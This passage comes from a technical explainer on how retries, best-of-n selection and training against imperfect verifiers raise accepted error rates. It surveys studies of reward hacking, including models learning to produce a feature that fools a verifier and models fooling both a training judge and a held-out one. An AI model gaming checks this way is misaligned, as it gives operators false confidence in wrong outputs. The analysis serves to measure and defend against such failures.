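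The system also has to learn how reliable each score is, and it gets labels only for the cases it defers, after they have passed through the queue. The algorithm, KL-PBD, estimates accuracy cautiously for any score with few labels, so it defers more of those cases and learns about them. SSV makes random checks for the same reason. In tests on mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account mattered when reviewers could not keep up with incoming cases.

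Saketos and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, however long the queue. If longer queues also make reviewers less accurate, each case added to the queue does more harm than their formula accounts for, and the threshold should fall further.

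## What changes when outputs are selected or trained to pass

So far, the coding model has written each patch once and verifier A has scored it once. But operators often let the model retry until an output passes, keep the highest-scoring of several outputs, or train the model on the verifier's scores. The outputs that reach users then differ from the ones on which the operator measured T and F, and more of them may be wrong than the operator would expect from those measurements.

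### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Suppose a verifier has T = 0.90 and F = 0.05. Half of the problems are easy, with 80% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The system retries each problem until the verifier accepts an answer or the attempts run out. For 1,000 problems, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
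| 1 | 405 | 28 | 93.6% |
| 2 | 541 | 48 | 91.8% |
| 5 | 664 | 93 | 87.7% |
| 10 | 748 | 134 | 84.8% |
| No limit | 826 | 174 | 82.6% |

Precision falls although the verifier is the same throughout. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula that explains why. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being correct, the verifier accepts an attempt with probability s = pT + (1 − p)F, and the chance of ending up with a correct answer within N attempts is

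(pT / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, the precision on that problem, doesn't depend on N. In the example it is 98.6% for every easy problem and 66.7% for every hard one. Extra attempts increase only the second factor, the chance that the verifier accepts something. The verifier accepts an output for most easy problems in the first attempt or two, so nearly all the later acceptances come from hard problems.

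The first attempt yields about 15 correct answers for every wrong one, the second 6.5 and the third 3.5, and the ratio then falls towards 2. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the operator should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free.

A stricter threshold or a better verifier changes the result as follows:

| Verifier | Precision, one attempt | Precision, no limit | Average attempts, no limit |
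|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.90, F = 0.05 | 93.6% | 82.6% | 4.4 |
| T = 0.45, F = 0.025 | 93.6% | 82.6% | 8.8 |
| T = 0.50, F = 0.01 | 97.6% | 92.1% | 9.7 |
| T = 0.90, F = 0.01 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 5.7 |

Halving both T and F still leaves precision unchanged and doubles the number of attempts. The stricter threshold in the third row helps because it raises T/F. Retrying also reduces the coverage lost to a stricter threshold, because a wrongly rejected answer usually leads only to another attempt.

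A simulation in *Give Up to Get More* shows the same asymmetry. The paper tests a method that spends more attempts on problems a related model has solved before, with an average of 16 attempts per problem. On hard sets, where 1% to 9% of attempts were correct, wrongly rejecting 20% of correct answers barely reduced the method's advantage. Wrongly accepting 2% of incorrect answers (F = 0.02) removed about 40% of the advantage, and accepting 5% removed nearly all of it. At F = 0.05, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer in 16 attempts at a problem the model can never solve is 56%.

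These calculations assume that F is the same for every problem. Suppose instead that F is 0.50 on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest, so that the average is still 0.05. Precision after one attempt is again 93.6%, but with unlimited attempts it rises to 95.2%, because where F is zero the system keeps trying until it finds a correct answer. Iyengar found a similar pattern in CodeContests, a set of programming-contest tasks, where F was zero for most problems and high for a few. An operator therefore can't predict the effect of retries from the average F and has to measure F for each problem.

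### Experiments with retries

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the original tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and the expanded tests of HumanEval+, mentioned earlier, to judge whether solutions were actually correct. Most models wrote at least 200 solutions per task. On both HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, solutions that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the expanded ones if they came from weaker models. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried, because their passing solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts.

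Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct answer a value of 1 and each wrong answer a penalty between 0 and 8. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Across the experiments, the best number was often below 10 and sometimes zero. Tasks tended to be either easy or hard for a given model, as in the example above. But the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with the number of attempts for some models than for others, and they could not explain why.

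These models are now several generations old. Iyengar's analysis is from October 2026 and covers 26 models, but it reuses published outputs, many from the same period, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for estimating current error rates.

The two papers' seemingly conflicting findings about which models are riskier can both hold because they measure different error rates. Iyengar measures F, the share of wrong solutions that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the accepted-error rate, the share of passing solutions that are wrong. Iyengar reports that F for the HumanEval tests rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues. Suppose the tests accept every correct solution. A model that is right 10% of the time, with F = 0.015, has an accepted-error rate of 11.9%. A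 stronger model that is right 90% of the time, with F = 0.31, makes mistakes that are harder to catch, but they are rare enough that its accepted-error rate is only 3.3%.

In Iyengar's data, resetting the threshold removed this effect for verifiers with graded scores. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Only 9 of the 19 did so after Iyengar set the thresholds to pass 90% of each model's correct answers. An operator who upgrades the coding model should measure T and F again. If the verifier is a pass/fail test suite, it may need new tests.

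The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the system can make. Iyengar examined an AI agent's attempts at real software issues, counting an issue with no accepted patch as a failure. With one attempt, requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

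Some systems use a verifier to check each step while the model is still writing, so small verifier errors can accumulate. If the verifier has an independent 2% chance of sending the model the wrong way at each step, a 30-step solution has a 45% chance of at least one wrong turn. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a method that sometimes removes earlier steps, and proves that it tolerates verifier errors better than methods that only add steps.

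### Keeping the highest-scoring output

In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The result depends on a part of the score range that an ordinary test hardly covers. Suppose every task is alike, so that each new patch is like a random draw from A's original 1,000. Suppose also that finer scores can rank the 320 patches in A's top group. In one case the group is equally reliable throughout. In the other, only 10 of the 20 highest-scoring patches are correct, compared with 290 of the remaining 300. The share of selected patches that are correct is then:

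| Patches written per task | Top group equally reliable | Highest 20 half wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| 6 | 92.2% | 89.5% |
| 20 | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 93.75% | 56.2% |

Precision measured at A's strict threshold would be 93.75% in both cases. But with 100 patches per task, the selected patch has an 87% chance of coming from the unreliable top 2%.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that, as n grows, average true quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the abstract, they call a rise followed by a fall inevitable, but the theorem also allows steady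 improvement.

The theorem is also too broad, because it covers any bounded measure of quality, and quality can change direction more than once as the score rises. Suppose the lowest-scoring 50% of outputs are wrong, the next 49% are correct, the next 0.99% are wrong and the top 0.01% are correct. Best-of-n then picks a correct output 49% of the time with one output, 92% with five, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. The conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once, as it probably does for many verifiers. An operator should still measure quality at several values of n.

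To find the best n, Khalaf and colleagues collect verifier scores and true ratings for a set of outputs once. The same data can be used to tune λ in a softer rule, which picks each output with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ it is best-of-n. In a controlled test, they made the score misleading for only the top 5% of outputs. From about 50 outputs per prompt, the tuned rule gave about 10% higher quality than picking the top-scoring output.

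They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores served as the ground truth. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning n or λ avoided the fall. If a small model's scores were misleading from the start, the best choice was to ignore them.

Softer selection helped less in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models, with 75 candidate actions at a time. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. No single level of softness gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations for every type of scoring error.

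Another remedy is to set an acceptance threshold and choose at random among the outputs that score above it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes this rule and proves that performance under it does not fall as n grows. In the patch example, choosing at random from A's top group gives 93.75% precision however many patches the model writes, even if half of the 20 highest-scoring patches are wrong. If the very highest scores are the most reliable, however, choosing at random does worse than picking the top-scoring output.

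*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of unusual outputs. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is atypical, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. In the paper's experiments, quality kept improving as n grew with this penalty, but rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n. The penalty may also reject good but unusual outputs.

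Iyengar's results show that neither picking the top-scoring output nor choosing among accepted outputs is always better. On the software issues, taking the top score beat every fixed threshold once the agent had at least two attempts. On GPQA, selecting by a combined score from several verifiers gave a correct answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for choosing among answers that a single AI judge had accepted.

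### Training on a score

Training can push a model much further towards high scores than selecting from a few outputs can. The simplest method is to train the model to imitate outputs that the verifier accepts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) notes that more sampling brings in solutions to problems the model almost never gets right. Suppose 1% of attempts at a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts all correct solutions (T = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (F = 0.05). Then 83% of accepted solutions are wrong, and the chance that the problem contributes at least one accepted solution to the data rises from 22% with 4 attempts to 98% with 64.

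Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its scores directly. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, usually based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the original model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the trained model with probability P(x), then

KL divergence = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if scoring errors are heavy-tailed, the same condition that made strict thresholds fail earlier. Suppose the original model produces an output with a score above t with probability 1/t³, and the trained model raises this probability to 1/t but otherwise behaves as before. For t = 100, training changes about 1% of outputs, the average score rises by about 1.5, and the KL divergence is 0.08. For t = 10,000, training changes only 0.01% of outputs, the average score rises by the same amount, and the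 divergence is only 0.002. Training can therefore raise the average score by any amount with almost no penalty. If the very high scores are due to errors, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all outputs are the same as before.

With an exponential tail, by contrast, raising the average score by 1 in this way requires a divergence of almost 1 at either value of t. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors have light tails and are independent of quality.

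The harmful models in the first proof are only some of those that score highly, and training may not find them. The two open reward models described earlier showed little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues estimated that a model producing the best sequence from their automated search 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. A score with an upper limit, such as pass or fail, rules out this particular failure.

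Later work offers a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan assume that the score has a correlation r with true quality on the original model's behaviour. They replace the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of P(x)/Q(x) − 1 over the trained model's outputs. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the original model, they prove that

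gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the score by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 6.25, true quality must rise by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 16, true quality may have fallen by as much as 0.5 standard deviations.

The χ² divergence also reflects the change that the KL divergence did not. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100 for t = 100 and about 10,000 for t = 10,000. A penalty can therefore still work with heavy tails if the score's variance is finite and the penalty uses the χ² divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this approach, in which the recommended penalty is proportional to √(1 − r²) and so gets stronger as the correlation weakens. In practice, an operator needs true labels to estimate r, and the bound gives no guarantee once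 the model has moved far enough.

### Training with a pass/fail verifier

In mathematics and coding, developers often reward a model with 1 if the verifier accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is T for a correct answer and F for a wrong one. Training compares each answer with others to the same question, so learning depends on the difference between these expected rewards, Youden's index (J = T − F). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the case in which the verifier's errors are random. If J is positive, the model learns, and errors mainly slow it down. If J is zero, the model makes no progress on average, and if J is negative, it gets worse.

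This suggests that the best threshold for training may not be the best one for releasing outputs. A's lenient setting has lower precision than its strict setting, but it gives a stronger training signal because its J is higher.

False rejections and false acceptances have different effects, even when J is the same. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with code in which J was 0.3 in every run. The model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for an accurate verifier.

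False rejections mostly remove useful feedback. In one study in the survey, correcting them raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. A model can also learn to write its answers in a form the checker recognizes, which is usually harmless.

False acceptances are more dangerous if the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi mainly conclude that whether the model can learn this matters more than how often the verifier errs. In one experiment, a model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, researchers deliberately made a verifier accept wrong answers that had a certain feature. The model learned to produce that feature, and its accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a different feature worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

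The same thing happens with unaltered verifiers. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs against an AI judge collapsed. But inadequate tests don't always cause this. In another study, weak code tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points and barely changed accuracy on better tests.

A verifier's error rate measured before training may change as the model is trained. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose F rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models it checked became stronger. This evidence is indirect because it compares different models rather than following one model through training.

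The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics. In one of them, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions. If a model improves even with random rewards, training it with a bad verifier could make the verifier look adequate.

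### How well the defences work

Like a stricter threshold, limits on attempts, softer selection and penalties for departing from the original model leave the verifier's ranking unchanged and give up some possible gains to avoid its worst errors. The loss may be small. Across 185 sets of scored answers, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, found that best-of-n accuracy was typically within about 3 points of its maximum by 10 attempts. Raising the acceptance threshold can also help with retries, but it can't remove false acceptances that already get the top score, and training tends to make those more common.

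Improving the verifier addresses the errors directly, but better results on a fixed test don't always carry over to training. Gupta and Joshi cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard one on a fixed test but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, retraining an AI judge on examples that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses caused by false acceptances, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judge 9% to 31% of the time.

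A *held-out verifier* is used only to check the results, not for retrying, selection or training. Suppose one has T = 0.90 and F = 0.05. In the retry example, it would accept about 85% of the answers that the system releases after one attempt and 75% of those it releases with unlimited attempts. The operator could tell from this drop that precision had fallen. If the held-out verifier instead accepts half of the wrong answers that the first verifier accepted, its acceptance rate falls only from 87% to 83%, which is easy to miss.

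Different verifiers often accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to fool both the judge they trained against and a stronger one that the researchers had kept for evaluation. A held-out verifier should therefore work differently from the one used for training or selection, for example by running code instead of reading it. A verifier also stops being held out if the operator uses its scores to decide which version of a model to keep.

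The most direct check is to have people label a fresh sample of the outputs that the system releases after retrying or selection. Labels on first attempts don't meet the exchangeability condition behind the earlier guarantees. In the retry example, those labels would support an error limit of 10%, but the system with unlimited attempts has an error rate of 17.4%. A sample of 100 released answers would contain about 17 errors. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of that size would contain 17 or more errors only about 2% of the time.

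Labels can also help the operator choose the number of attempts. As with thresholds, picking the best number from 1 to 64 on one sample favours a number that scored well by chance. To avoid this, Sarkar and Baichoo calculate error margins that hold for all 64 numbers at once. For 100 questions and a margin of about 3 points, a standard method needs 192,000 generated answers, and theirs needed 79,133. Far fewer answers need labels, because the selected answer changes only when a new one beats every earlier score. With 64 answers in random order and no ties, an answer is newly selected 4.7 times on average, counting the first.

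During training, the labels need to be updated as the model changes. In the experiment with the deliberately flawed verifier, using a perfectly accurate verifier on every tenth training step was enough to turn a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required accurate verdicts on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the flawed verifier rewarded.
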